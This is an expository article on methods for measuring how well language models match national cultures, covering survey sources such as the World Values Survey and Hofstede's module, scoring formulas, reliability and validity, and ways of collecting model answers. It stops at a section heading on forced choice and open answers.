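# Measuring how well language models fit national cultures: methods, metrics and pitfalls

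## What cultural alignment means and how it is tested

Cultural alignment is how closely a language model's answers or behaviour match what people in a given culture believe, value or expect. Researchers often define a culture as a country, and in many other studies as the speakers of one language. They have measured cultural alignment since 2022, mostly by asking a model questions from international opinion surveys and comparing its answers with those of a country's inhabitants. Cultural alignment matters because people in many countries ask the same few models for advice, and advice that suits one country can be rude or useless in another.

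A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing to compute the probability of each possible next word (strictly, each fragment of a word). Given a text, called the prompt, the model picks a fragment, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the reply is complete. It usually picks at random, weighted by those probabilities, and the resulting reply is called a sampled answer. The same prompt sent ten times may produce seven replies of "agree" and three of "disagree". A setting called temperature controls how random the picks are, and at zero the model always takes the most probable fragment. Whereas a person usually has one answer to a survey question, a model has a spread of answers that depends on the prompt.

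Published definitions of cultural alignment differ on whether it is a process, an ability or a degree. *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) defines it as the process of aligning a system with the shared beliefs, values and norms of its users. Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025), in *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, define it as an ability to adjust to a cultural context. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, define it as the degree to which a model's behaviour reflects common beliefs in a culture about what is desirable and proper. Tests can only measure a degree, so people who measure alignment use something like this last definition, even if their papers state a different one.

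### Four things under one name

Iran has a system of ritual politeness called taarof, in which people make offers they expect the other person to refuse. At the end of a ride, a taxi driver may say "Be my guest this time", and custom requires the passenger to insist on paying.

To test values, a researcher might ask a model how important religion is in life and compare its answer with Iranians' answers. To test knowledge, they might ask it to explain taarof, the Iranian custom of ritual politeness. To test judgment, they might describe a passenger who thanks a driver for politely refusing the fare and leaves, and ask how rude that was, expecting the model to judge by Iranian norms. To test behaviour, they might have the model play the passenger and see whether it insists on paying. A model could explain taarof perfectly and still not insist on paying when it plays the passenger.

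Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, ran the behaviour test with 450 role-play scenes and five models, most of them from 2024. Where custom called for taarof, the models replied appropriately in 34 to 42% of scenes, compared with 81.8% for native Persian speakers. Where taarof would have been out of place, they did so in 76 to 93%. A general-purpose politeness classifier rated about 84% of Llama 3's replies as polite, but only 42% met Iranian expectations. A typical mistake was to accept a kind offer at once.

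Nobody asked these models to explain taarof, so we can't tell from the figures whether they lacked the knowledge or failed to apply it. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested both knowledge and its application on the same taboos, collected for 77 countries and territories. For example, a green hat is a bad gift for a man in China because it implies that his spouse is unfaithful. Some questions asked directly whether such a gift is acceptable, while others hid the taboo inside an innocent-looking request. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, answered 71% of the direct questions correctly in English but gave a harmful or offensive reply to 87% of the requests with a hidden taboo.

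Those two percentages are not directly comparable, because random guessing would get about half of the yes-or-no questions right. If the model guessed whenever it did not know the answer, 71% correct means that it knew roughly 42% of the taboos. Had it applied all of that knowledge, it would have offended in at most about 58% of the hidden questions. Lack of knowledge therefore explains a good part of the failure, but not all of it.

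Values and norm judgements differ in people too. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), participants from Brazil and India left more room for personal preference in their own choices than in their judgements of the norm, while participants from the United States and South Africa left less. The differences were modest, but they mean that a survey of what people want for themselves is a poor standard for scoring a test of etiquette. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) instead tests norm judgement using ratings of how acceptable people in 90 societies find the behaviour in 150 everyday scenarios.

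Few papers measure more than one of these things. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) classified over 375 papers on culture and language technology and identified nine separate capabilities, among them predicting survey answers, behaving in line with a culture's values, and knowing facts about it. Of the papers that proposed a new evaluation system, 94% targeted exactly one capability.

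### Default answers and country prompts

A default answer is a model's response to a prompt that names no country or person. A country prompt instructs the model to answer as a person from a named country would. Bravansky and colleagues, for example, used "From now on, respond as someone from [country] would." Default answers matter to people who ask a question without saying where they live, while country prompts matter to those who want to know what a place is like, such as novelists or market researchers.

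Testing a model with and without naming a country can give very different impressions of it. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on thousands of everyday situations, with and without a sentence saying where the scene took place. In one situation, a guest at a birthday party hands the host a wrapped present, and the model has to advise the host. The documented Indonesian custom is to set the present aside and open it later. When the prompt named no country, the advice fitted local custom more often for five English-speaking countries than for the other 70, by 22 to 26 percentage points depending on the model. Naming the country cut the gap to between 7 and 9 points. If nothing in the prompt points to Indonesia, an answer that misses Indonesian custom is evidence of whose customs the model follows by default, and not quite an error.

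*Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) points out that a poor default answer does not prove that a model is incapable of a suitable one. Nor does a suitable answer to a prompt that names a nationality prove that the model itself leans toward that culture. According to *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026), such prompts mix up the knowledge a model can produce about a culture with the model's own cultural leaning.

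A prompt that doesn't name a country can still suggest one. In the taarof experiment, deleting "in Iran" from the English prompts made little difference to the larger models' scores, but translating the scenes into Persian raised the score of one of them, DeepSeek V3, from 36.6% to 68.6%. The language was itself a cue to the country, and apparently a much stronger one than the country's name.

### The smallest complete test

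A complete test needs one question, one country, some model answers and a score. Take a survey question on whether it is justifiable to claim government benefits to which one is not entitled, with three options, and take Egypt as the country. The researcher looks up how Egyptian respondents answered, sends the question to the model ten times with a country prompt, and counts the replies. The figures here are invented:

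| Option | Egyptian respondents | Model's ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Never justifiable | 60% | 90% |
| Something in between | 30% | 10% |
| Always justifiable | 10% | 0% |

A simple score is the overlap between the columns, calculated by adding up the smaller share for each option. Here, that is 60 + 10 + 0 = 70%, or 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Every step involved a choice. Another question might have shown a closer or worse fit. The country's figures come from a sample of its people in a particular year. The researcher could have asked the model to report what people in Egypt believe rather than to answer in their place. The prompt could also have described one particular Egyptian or been written in Arabic. The researcher could have let the model reason before answering or write freely, but would then have had to decide how to treat replies that fit none of the options. A researcher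 who compared only the most common answers would have found "never justifiable" in both columns and given the model full marks.

*Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024) tested alignment with Egypt and the United States using 30 of the 259 questions in the World Values Survey, a repeated survey of values in many countries. The researchers selected 303 profiles of real respondents per country, matched on sex, age, social class, education and marital status, and told the model to answer as each of these people. The model answered four wordings of each question five times each, at a temperature of 0.7. Only the majority answer for each wording counted, so a three-to-two split was recorded the same way as a unanimous answer. The researchers also dropped every case in which the matched Egyptian and American had given the same answer.

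They then scored each answer against that of the real respondent in two ways. The hard score gives a point for an exact match and nothing otherwise. The soft score gives partial credit when the options form a scale:

$$\text{credit} = 1 - \frac{|\hat{y} - y|}{n - 1}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the position of the model's answer, $y$ is the position of the respondent's answer, and $n$ is the number of options. On a four-point scale, an answer one step off earns two thirds of a point. With English prompts, GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, scored 23.4% for Egypt on the hard score and 47.1% on the soft one. For the United States it scored 40.2% and 66.0%. Both scores rank the countries in the same order, but the model appears to do much better on Egypt under the soft score, even though its answers are the same.

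The way of asking also matters. Bravansky and colleagues put 72 two-option questions to GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and compared its answers with those of Chinese respondents. Similarity was 0.60 when the model could output only a number, 0.68 when it reasoned first, and 0.65 when it wrote free-form text such as an article or speech. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the evidence for this ranking is weak. The 0.65 also excludes the 40% of free-form texts that took no classifiable stand.

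### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it captures what people take it to capture. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) follows classical test theory in treating reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity. Suppose a learner driver scores 46 out of 50 on the written theory test on Monday and 47 on Friday. The test is reliable, and it is probably a valid measure of how well she knows the traffic rules, but not of whether she can park a van. If her score had fallen to 20 by Friday, nobody could use the test as a measure of anything.

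An early study of ChatGPT shows how unreliable tests of cultural alignment can be. In *Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT the 24 questions of a survey by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, which condenses a country's answers into six scores, such as individualism. They opened each question either with "For an average Chinese" or with a phrase about the Chinese culture setting. The two openings ask for much the same thing, yet the model picked the same option on only 58% of the questions. Its six scores had a correlation of −0.77 with the real Chinese scores under the first opening and 0.32 under the second, though with so few scores, neither correlation was statistically significant. A researcher who tried only one opening could still have reported that ChatGPT had Chinese culture backwards, or that it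 had it roughly right, depending on the opening.

Nguyen and Ahmad split the variation in a model's survey answers into sampling chance, prompt wording, and any remaining cultural signal. They divide the first two by the spread between models and treat a ratio above 1 as a failure of validity. Strictly, this tests reliability. A model that answered 5 to every question, every time, would pass with a ratio of zero, whether or not its answers had anything to do with culture.

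Validity is harder to establish because no formula settles it. Researchers have to argue that agreement with Egyptians about unearned benefits is a sign of broader alignment with Egypt, and then collect evidence for that claim. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, reports widespread gaps in this kind of argument and evidence, so the problem is not limited to tests of culture.

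### How the field began, and what stood in for culture

This research began with two papers from March 2022. In *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022) tested three multilingual models of an older type that fills in blanks. They turned survey questions into sentences such as "Having sufficient time for personal or home life is ___", translated them into 13 languages, and compared how probable the models made "important" and "unimportant". The answers varied by language but only weakly matched surveys of the corresponding countries. In *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*, Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 texts that expressed strong values from several countries and examined its responses. Some of the values shifted towards those dominant in the United States. The study was exploratory and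 did not score the examples. The suspected cause was the training text, over 93% of which was English. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, researchers could put survey questions to a model directly, and the number of such studies grew quickly.

In 2024, Adilazuarda and colleagues reviewed 90 papers on culture in language models, published from 2020 onwards, and found that none explicitly defined culture. Instead, the papers used proxies, which are measurable things that stand in for culture. To identify whose culture they were studying, 37 papers used a region, often a country, 35 used a language, and 17 used both. Of the 55 papers that the reviewers could classify by the aspect of culture studied, 25 dealt only with emotions and values. Kinship, notions of time, and the topics that people in a culture find worth discussing had received little or no attention. Adilazuarda and colleagues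 accept the use of proxies, since nobody has a definition of culture precise enough to compute with, but they ask researchers to say which proxy they used.

Language is a poor proxy for national culture when several countries share it. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) gives the example of a question in Spanish, which may come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires. Arora and colleagues limited the problem by choosing languages spoken mostly in one country or a small region, such as Greek, Korean and Vietnamese, but this left out English, Spanish and Arabic.

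Country is easier to defend as a proxy because surveys report their results by country, but it has the opposite fault of lumping unlike people together. Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, read the limitations sections of 57 papers from 2022 to 2024. Of the 57, 36% used nationality as the proxy, and 28% listed as a limitation that their proxy was too coarse to show variation within a group.

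## Human surveys that stand in for a country

Most tests of cultural alignment take their human answers from a few surveys that social scientists designed to compare people. The most common source is the World Values Survey, which runs in waves lasting several years. GESIS's *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* lists 97,220 respondents from 66 countries and territories in wave 7, the latest published wave. Nearly all the interviews took place between 2017 and 2022, but a final update in April 2024 added Indian data from 2023, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions* page.

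The World Values Survey covers adults living in private households, whatever their nationality, citizenship or language. National teams draw probability samples, in which respondents are selected by chance rather than by the interviewer. The rules require an effective sample of 1,200, or 1,000 in countries with fewer than 2 million inhabitants and at least 1,500 in large, diverse countries such as China and Brazil. An effective sample of 1,200 is as precise as a simple random sample of 1,200 people, but it usually takes more than 1,200 interviews because neighbours tend to answer alike. Argentina, Chile and Uruguay planned smaller samples than the rules require.

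The European Values Study asks many of the same questions as the World Values Survey. Researchers merge the two surveys' records, going back to 1981, into the Integrated Values Surveys. Merging adds countries but loses questions. The joint file for 2017 to 2022 covers 92 countries and has 231 variables, compared with 613 in the World Values Survey alone.

Durmus and colleagues compiled GlobalOpinionQA in 2023 from multiple-choice questions in the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys. For each question, it lists the share of each country's respondents who chose each option.

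The European Social Survey began in 2002. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) used its eleventh wave, for which 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel were interviewed in 2023 and 2024. They chose it partly because the World Values Survey's questions and results are very likely in models' training text. A model trained on Egypt's results can repeat them, and its score is then a poor guide to how well it would do on questions without published results.

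### One Hofstede dimension, worked through

Geert Hofstede's Values Survey Module, the questionnaire that Cao and colleagues gave ChatGPT, is much shorter than these surveys. It grew out of a comparison of employees at IBM subsidiaries in 40 countries around 1970. The current version, from 2013, has four questions on each of six dimensions: power distance (how far people accept unequal power), individualism, masculinity (a preference for achievement and material success), uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence.

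Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, give the manual's formula for individualism:

$$\text{IDV} = 35(m_4 - m_1) + 35(m_9 - m_6) + C$$

Here $m_k$ is a group's mean answer to question $k$, on a scale from 1 ("of utmost importance") to 5 ("of very little or no importance"). $C$ is a constant that the researcher chooses, usually to bring the scores between 0 and 100. Take two invented countries:

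| How important in an ideal job? | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Time for personal or home life | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 4. Security of employment | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 6. Interesting work | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 9. A job respected by family and friends | 2.9 | 1.9 |

Before adding the constant, country A scores 35 × 0.4 + 35 × 1.1 = 52.5, and country B scores 35 × (−0.2) + 35 × (−0.1) = −10.5. With a constant of 40, the scores become 92.5 and 29.5. The constant doesn't affect the 63-point gap, which is close to the 66-point gap between Hofstede's published scores for the United States (91) and Saudi Arabia (25).

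The large weights make the result sensitive to single questions. If country B's mean answer on job security rose by half a step, its score would rise by 17.5 points. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), which administered the module to language models, traces most of the differences within each dimension to one or two questions.

Both *CulFiT* (2025) and *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning* (2025) miscopy the masculinity formula, printing a weight of 25 for a term where the manual has 35. If they also used 25 in their calculations, their masculinity scores are not on Hofstede's scale.

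### Why the module cannot score a single model

The official page for Geert Hofstede's *Values Survey Module* says the questionnaire is only for comparing matched samples from two or more societies, meaning samples that are alike in everything measurable except nationality. The page rules out single-country studies and warns individuals that their scores "do not reveal your culture", because nobody can separate the influence of a person's society from that of their character.

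Hofstede wrote in 2013 that new samples usually reproduce the differences between countries, but that nobody should expect them to reproduce the published scores themselves. He was responding to a study in which two researchers gave an earlier version of his survey module to 329 students from seven Arab societies at a university in the United Arab Emirates. They compared the students' scores with those of Arab IBM employees from around 1970 and reported with surprise that the two differed. Hofstede replied that the surprise "would only have been justified if the scores had been similar", since students and IBM staff differ in age, work and generation.

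A language model answering without a country prompt is a single unmatched respondent, so the same objection applies. The constant adds a further problem because it can change which country the model matches. If a model's individualism score is 20 before the constant is added, a constant of 5 raises it to 25, the same as Saudi Arabia's, while a constant of 71 raises it to 91, the same as that of the United States. The country scores are published without their constants, so the data can't show which constant is right.

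Researchers have measured the distance anyway. *CulFiT* calculates the Euclidean distance between a model's six scores and a country's published ones. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) rescales the models' scores to the published 0 to 100 range, which makes the two sets look comparable but doesn't recover the missing constants.

Asseri and Asseri avoid the problem by comparing a model with itself. They had it answer as matched Saudi and American personas, subtracted one set of scores from the other so that the constants cancelled, and compared the result with the published Saudi–American difference. This is close to how Hofstede meant people to use the module. It tests whether a model can distinguish between two countries, but cannot show whose values the model expresses by default.

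### Objections to Hofstede, and the replies

Critics object that IBM employees were mostly well-paid, highly educated, male white-collar workers, and that one score per country treats a national culture as uniform and fixed. Hofstede replied that the narrow sample is useful because staff of one company doing the same jobs differ mainly in nationality, so differences in their answers are easier to attribute to it. This supports using the scores to compare countries, but it's a weak reason to treat a country's score as a description of everyone who lives there.

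A more damaging objection is that the questions may not measure the dimensions they are meant to measure. In *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, Gerlach and Eriksson (2021) tested the questions for three of the six dimensions on 22,863 people, mostly students, in 57 countries. They calculated Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to questions about the same thing vary together. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.70. Across countries, it was 0.04 for individualism, 0.31 for indulgence and −0.71 for power distance. The negative value means that answers to the power distance questions tended to move in opposite directions. The resulting country scores correlated only weakly with the published ones, at 0.23, 0.28 and 0.17 respectively.

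In response to an earlier finding of low reliability, Hofstede argued that the questions had to be reliable because other research had established the validity of the country scores, and that poorly matched samples could explain the result. Gerlach and Eriksson repeated the alpha calculation using only female students aged 18 to 28, a much better matched group, and alpha stayed below 0.40. Their samples were also at least somewhat representative, since a separate measure of how much people value autonomy correlated at 0.65 with World Values Survey data. Hofstede has some support from a meta-analysis of replications, many of which used other questionnaires. It found country differences fairly similar to the original ones, although the match had weakened over time and selective publication may have exaggerated it.

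The published scores may still carry information about countries, but the 2013 questionnaire seems a poor way to reproduce them. A model that perfectly imitated the people in Gerlach and Eriksson's samples would show the same weak correlation with the published scores, so a researcher who tested it against those scores would wrongly mark it as inaccurate.

The reference scores can also change. The Culture Factor, formerly called Hofstede Insights, now publishes scores based on a newer study, so two papers that compare models with "Hofstede's scores" may use different numbers.

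### How the Inglehart–Welzel map is built

The Inglehart–Welzel cultural map plots each country as a point on a plane. It has become a popular way to show a model's cultural position since Tao and colleagues placed five GPT models on it in 2024. Nguyen and Ahmad rebuilt the map from ten items in the Integrated Values Surveys. Eight are questions about happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion and national pride. The other two are indices that combine several answers, one for putting self-expression ahead of economic and physical security and one for valuing independence in children.

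The first step is to average each country's answers to each item. The researcher then standardises the averages, so that an item with a ten-point scale doesn't outweigh one with two options:

$$z_{cj} = \frac{m_{cj} - \bar{m}_j}{s_j}$$

Here $m_{cj}$ is country $c$'s mean on item $j$, while $\bar{m}_j$ and $s_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of that item across countries. Each country is now a list of ten numbers. Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of the ten that differs most between countries:

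$$PC_{1,c} = w_1 z_{c1} + w_2 z_{c2} + \dots + w_{10} z_{c10}$$

The second weighted sum is uncorrelated with the first and captures as much of the remaining difference as possible. Nguyen and Ahmad stretch and shift the two sums to fit the published map, using $x = 1.81\,PC_1 + 0.38$ and $y = 1.61\,PC_2 - 0.01$. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, such as an emphasis on security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and taking part in politics. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. To place a model, the researcher standardises its ten answers in the same way and applies the same weights.

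Reducing a country's survey answers to a point on the map loses a good deal of information. Averaging removes disagreement. A country where half the people rate the importance of God at 1 and half at 10 has a mean of 5.5, the same as a country split evenly between 5 and 6. The ten items also yield ten components, of which the map keeps only two. A model can therefore share a country's exact position on the map while differing from it on items such as trust and petitions, as long as the differences cancel in both weighted sums.

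The weights also depend on which countries are included. Nguyen and Ahmad kept only the 88 countries with complete data on all ten items, whereas Tao and colleagues used 107. Changing the tone of the prompt could also move a model's position by as much as 2.4 map units, about the distance between some countries.

### Is a country a sensible unit?

Social scientists disagree about how much nations matter for values. Wightman and colleagues cite Fischer and Schwartz (2011), who argue that values vary much more within countries than between them, and Akaliyski and colleagues (2021), who argue that nations shape people's values more than demographic groups or shared religions do.

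Wightman and colleagues compared ten language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, with every respondent in the European Social Survey. They asked each model 47 questions about values and opinions, 20 times each, in English and without a country prompt, and took the most frequent answer to each question. After dropping eight questions that some models would not answer, they scored each model against each person, with partial credit for near misses. Their formula is the soft score that AlKhamissi and colleagues used, except that it divides the distance between the two answers by the number of options rather than by that number minus one. The models' average scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.75.

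The models agreed most with Swedes and least with Bulgarians, with a gap of 0.090 in average agreement. No personal trait produced a gap that large. Protestants scored 0.051 above the lowest-scoring religious groups, Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians. People living comfortably on their income scored 0.039 above those finding it hardest to get by, and women scored 0.010 above men.

Differences in who lives in each country, such as the share of graduates, explain little of why agreement with models varies between countries. Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of 15 traits, including age, education, income, occupation and religion. The spread between countries shrank by only 1 to 15%, depending on the model, so something about living in Sweden beyond these traits goes with agreeing more with these models.

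They then tried to predict each person's score. Country alone explained 7 to 28% of the variation, about as much as all 15 traits together, or more. Country and traits combined explained 28 to 43%. But on 21 questions about abstract personal values, such as how important it is to be creative or to follow rules, country explained much less for most of the models. Nationality seems to matter more for opinions on public issues, which depend on a country's politics and media, than for personal values.

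These percentages describe how much people vary in their agreement with a model, not how much they vary in their values. If a model answers 3 on a five-point scale, people at opposite ends of the scale, who answer 1 and 5, get the same score. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large tended to pick the middle option, so the study's results for these two models probably understate how much people differ.

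Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, looked instead at whether people in a country agree enough to have a shared answer. They used cultural consensus theory, a method from anthropology. It correlates every respondent's answers with every other respondent's and runs a principal component analysis on the resulting table. The strength of the consensus is the share of variation that the first component accounts for:

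$$VE = \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_N}$$

where $\lambda_r$ is the amount accounted for by component $r$. People who follow the shared pattern closely get a high "competence" score, and the consensus answer to each question is an average that gives them more weight.

Pothugunta and Lalor compared human answers on 12 topics from the World Values Survey with those of ten models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, each asked with six country prompts. The human answers came from five countries with low ethnic diversity (Armenia, Germany, Greece, Japan and the Netherlands) and five with high diversity (Colombia, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru and the United States). On corruption, the models' consensus answer matched the human one on 88% of questions in the less diverse countries and 80% in the more diverse ones, and in both groups the models agreed with each other more than the people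 did. On happiness and well-being, the models' consensus was weaker than the human one, by 0.31 in the less diverse countries and 0.03 in the more diverse ones.

Ethnic diversity made a statistically significant difference to the strength of consensus only on happiness, and it did not significantly affect how often the answers matched on any topic. With five countries in each group, though, the study could easily miss a real effect. On security, the answers matched 77% of the time in the diverse countries and 37% in the others, and even that gap was not statistically significant. It is also questionable to compare agreement among 60 combinations of model and prompt with agreement among a thousand people. The study provides little evidence either way on whether diverse countries make worse units of analysis.

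### Sampling, translation and answering habits

Even a perfect sampling procedure leaves some error. For a share $p$ estimated from an effective sample of $n$ people, the 95% margin is about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In a simple random sample of 1,200 people, a share of 50% has a 95% margin of error of 2.8 percentage points, so if a model's answers are within two or three points of a country's, the survey can't show a closer match. According to the catalogue record of the joint EVS/WVS file, 8 of 16 countries in the European Values Study set sample-size targets below the study's threshold. Germany, Iceland, the Netherlands and Switzerland used interviewers for only part of their samples, and people may answer sensitive questions differently when no interviewer is present.

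Respondents in different countries usually read different translations, so part of a difference between countries may come from the wording. The download page for Geert Hofstede's *VSM 2013* offers translations sent in by users and posted "without quality control". Asseri and Asseri found that translation can affect a model's answers. They tested JEV, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, and varied the languages of the persona description and the questions. The gap between its Saudi and American personas, measured along the direction of the published gap, covered about 100% of that gap with English questions and about 71% with Arabic ones. The language of the persona description made little difference. The gap on whether an organisation's rules should never be broken almost vanished with Arabic questions. They used only one Arabic translation, so the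 cause could be the language or that translator's choices.

Even a well-translated question may not measure the same thing in every country, a property called measurement invariance. Wightman and colleagues cite research finding that the World Values Survey's main value scales lack it outside rich democracies. Those other countries also tend to be the most culturally distant from most models. The evidence for invariance is stronger for the European Social Survey's questions on personal values.

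Some populations also favour the ends of a scale, and others the middle, whatever the question. A model that always chose 3 out of 5 would never score below 0.6 on Wightman and colleagues' formula, and it would do best in countries where people avoid strong answers. The team checked for this and found that it did not explain their main results, though it may have contributed to the results for the two models that favoured the middle. Hofstede's formulas offer some protection because they subtract one answer from another, which cancels the shift if people in a country rate everything as half a step more important but does not correct for answers stretched towards both ends.

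### Countries change, and the data age

*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana et al., 2026) collected 10,360 cases in which a survey asked the same question in the same country in two different years. The data come from the World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme and cover 72 countries between 1985 and 2022. For each case, the paper measured how far the distribution of responses moved between the two years, using the Wasserstein distance scaled so that 0 means no change and 1 means that everyone moved from one end of the response scale to the other.

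About a quarter of the cases were stable, with a shift of 0.03 or less, and about 21% had moved by at least 0.10. In Bangladesh, the share of people calling army rule "very bad" fell from 70.1% in 1996 to 38.9% in 2018, a shift of about 0.25. "Very bad" was still the most common answer, so a test based only on the most common answer would have shown no change. The most common answer stayed the same in 68% of the cases that had shifted.

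Saha and colleagues then asked six models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, to predict the percentages for each year. They kept the three quarters of question-and-country combinations on which each model did best. Where opinion had changed, both of a model's predictions were closer to the same year's data in 80 to 87% of cases. Each prediction was closer to its own year's data in only 9 to 15% of cases. When the prompt named no year, the newest survey was the best match less than half the time, and naming a year improved about as many predictions as it worsened.

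This test measured models' knowledge of countries, and their default answers may go out of date differently. Still, the result makes a poor score harder to interpret. A model that scores poorly against wave 7 might be describing the country as it was in 1999, or it might be describing the country as it is in 2026 and losing points because the survey is from 2018. Saha and colleagues note that wave 8 had not yet come out, so for now researchers can't use the World Values Survey to tell which has happened.

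### Averages, majorities and minorities

The European results also show that a model could closely match a country's average or most common answer and still fit some groups badly. The models agreed least with Muslims, at 0.035 below the average person, and people who did not feel part of their country's ethnic majority were 0.010 below it. Cultural consensus theory has this limitation by design, because it gives people who dissent from the shared pattern less weight in the consensus answer. Durmus and colleagues acknowledged the difficulty with averaging when they introduced GlobalOpinionQA, but left open how to treat a country whose inhabitants disagree, as Pothugunta and Lalor point out.

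The usual way to account for disagreement within a country is to compare full response distributions. If 60% of respondents say yes and 40% say no, a model should say yes in about 60% of its answers, and a model that always says yes should lose points. Otherwise, the test would reward models for ignoring the 40%.

However, matching the distribution of survey answers can make a model agree less often with the people who use it. If 60% of users would answer yes to a question, a model that always answers yes agrees with 60% of them. A model that answers yes at random 60% of the time agrees with a randomly chosen user only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. It gives users in the minority their own answer in 40% of replies instead of none, but it gives users in the majority an answer they disagree with just as often. The second model is clearly better for simulating a survey, but the choice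 is less obvious for advising one person at a time, where knowing who is asking would help more.

A distribution also doesn't show who holds which view. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that national distributions can hide differences between regional, demographic or cultural groups. If nearly all of the 40% belong to one religious minority, a model can match the national figures perfectly and still give members of that minority the majority's answer most of the time. Researchers can split the survey by group, but the samples soon become small. A minority that makes up a tenth of a 1,200-person sample has 120 respondents, which gives a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way.

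## Collecting a model's answers

A country's response distribution is a tally of people's answers, but a model has no population to survey, so researchers have to decide what to count. Five methods are common, and each treats the model as a different kind of respondent.

| What the researcher records | What the model stands for |
|---|---|
| Option probabilities: how probable the model makes each option as the next piece of text | A population, with each probability read as a share of people |
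| The single most likely answer | One person with one opinion |
| Many sampled answers | A crowd, with each reply counted as a person |
| A stated distribution: percentages the model writes out for all the options | A pollster reporting on other people |
| Free text that a coder later matches to an option | An interviewee whose opinion the coder works out |

Suppose 60% of a country's people agree with a statement and 40% disagree. A model gives "agree" a probability of 95%, but writes 65% and 35% when asked for percentages. Its most likely answer is "agree", its option probabilities are 35 points off, and its stated distribution is 5 points off. Twenty sampled answers would include about one "disagree", which would be a realistic spread for one person asked twenty times, but not for a country.

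With enough samples, the share of each answer should match the probability the model gives that option, provided the temperature is 1 and the model replies with only an option. Sampling works with any model, but many companies reveal only some of the probabilities. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) point out in *Survey Response Generation* that OpenAI's interface returned only the 20 most probable tokens, so an option could be missing. A model may also start with "My answer is", in which case the first token isn't an option.

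### Stated percentages and sampled answers

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, told a model how likely a biased coin was to land heads and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities it gave to "H" and "T" were far from those in the prompt. It came much closer when it wrote out 30 flips or stated the percentages.

They then asked five models to reproduce how particular groups, such as US Democrats or the people of a country, had answered opinion questions. They scored the results by total variation distance, which is 1 minus the overlap between two distributions, so lower is better. GPT-4 scored 0.229 with stated percentages, 0.278 with a run of 30 answers and 0.550 with option probabilities. Giving every option an equal share would have scored 0.363, so a researcher who looked only at option probabilities would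 have concluded that GPT-4 did worse than that. Much of the error came from overconfidence, and the score improved to 0.273 after the team evened out the probabilities with a standard correction.

When a model gives 30 answers in one reply, each answer can depend on the ones before it, and the model may vary them for that reason, so they are not equivalent to 30 separate samples. The sample is also small. Even 30 answers drawn from the real human distribution gave an average error of 0.115.

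Ahnert and colleagues compared eight methods of collecting answers from ten models, using 32 million simulated answers about voting and social change in the United States and Germany. They described real respondents to the models one at a time and averaged the answers by group. Asking models to state a percentage for each answer option matched the groups' real distributions best in three of the four surveys. In the two German surveys, the distance from the real distribution was 0.22 and 0.30 smaller with this method than with the probabilities the models assigned to the options. Letting models reason before answering did not reliably improve the match.

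Accurate stated percentages are evidence that a model has learned about a country, perhaps from the survey's published results, but the model may not answer its users in those proportions. Meister and colleagues found that the error for Anthropic's Opus model was 44% larger when it gave a run of answers than when it stated percentages. Stated percentages are therefore a sensible choice for forecasting a survey, while sampled answers are closer to what users see.

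Hou and Wang (2026) explain in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* that stated percentages also can't replace a set of individual respondents. Suppose half of a country's people say that God is very important to them, half say that abortion is never justifiable, and 40% say both. A model could state both 50% figures correctly without showing how many people hold both views. If a researcher collects the two answers separately for the same described person, the answers will be unrelated, and only about 25% of the simulated people will hold both views. This doesn't affect the Inglehart–Welzel map, which uses country averages, but it rules out any analysis of how individuals' opinions are related.

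### Forced choice and open answers

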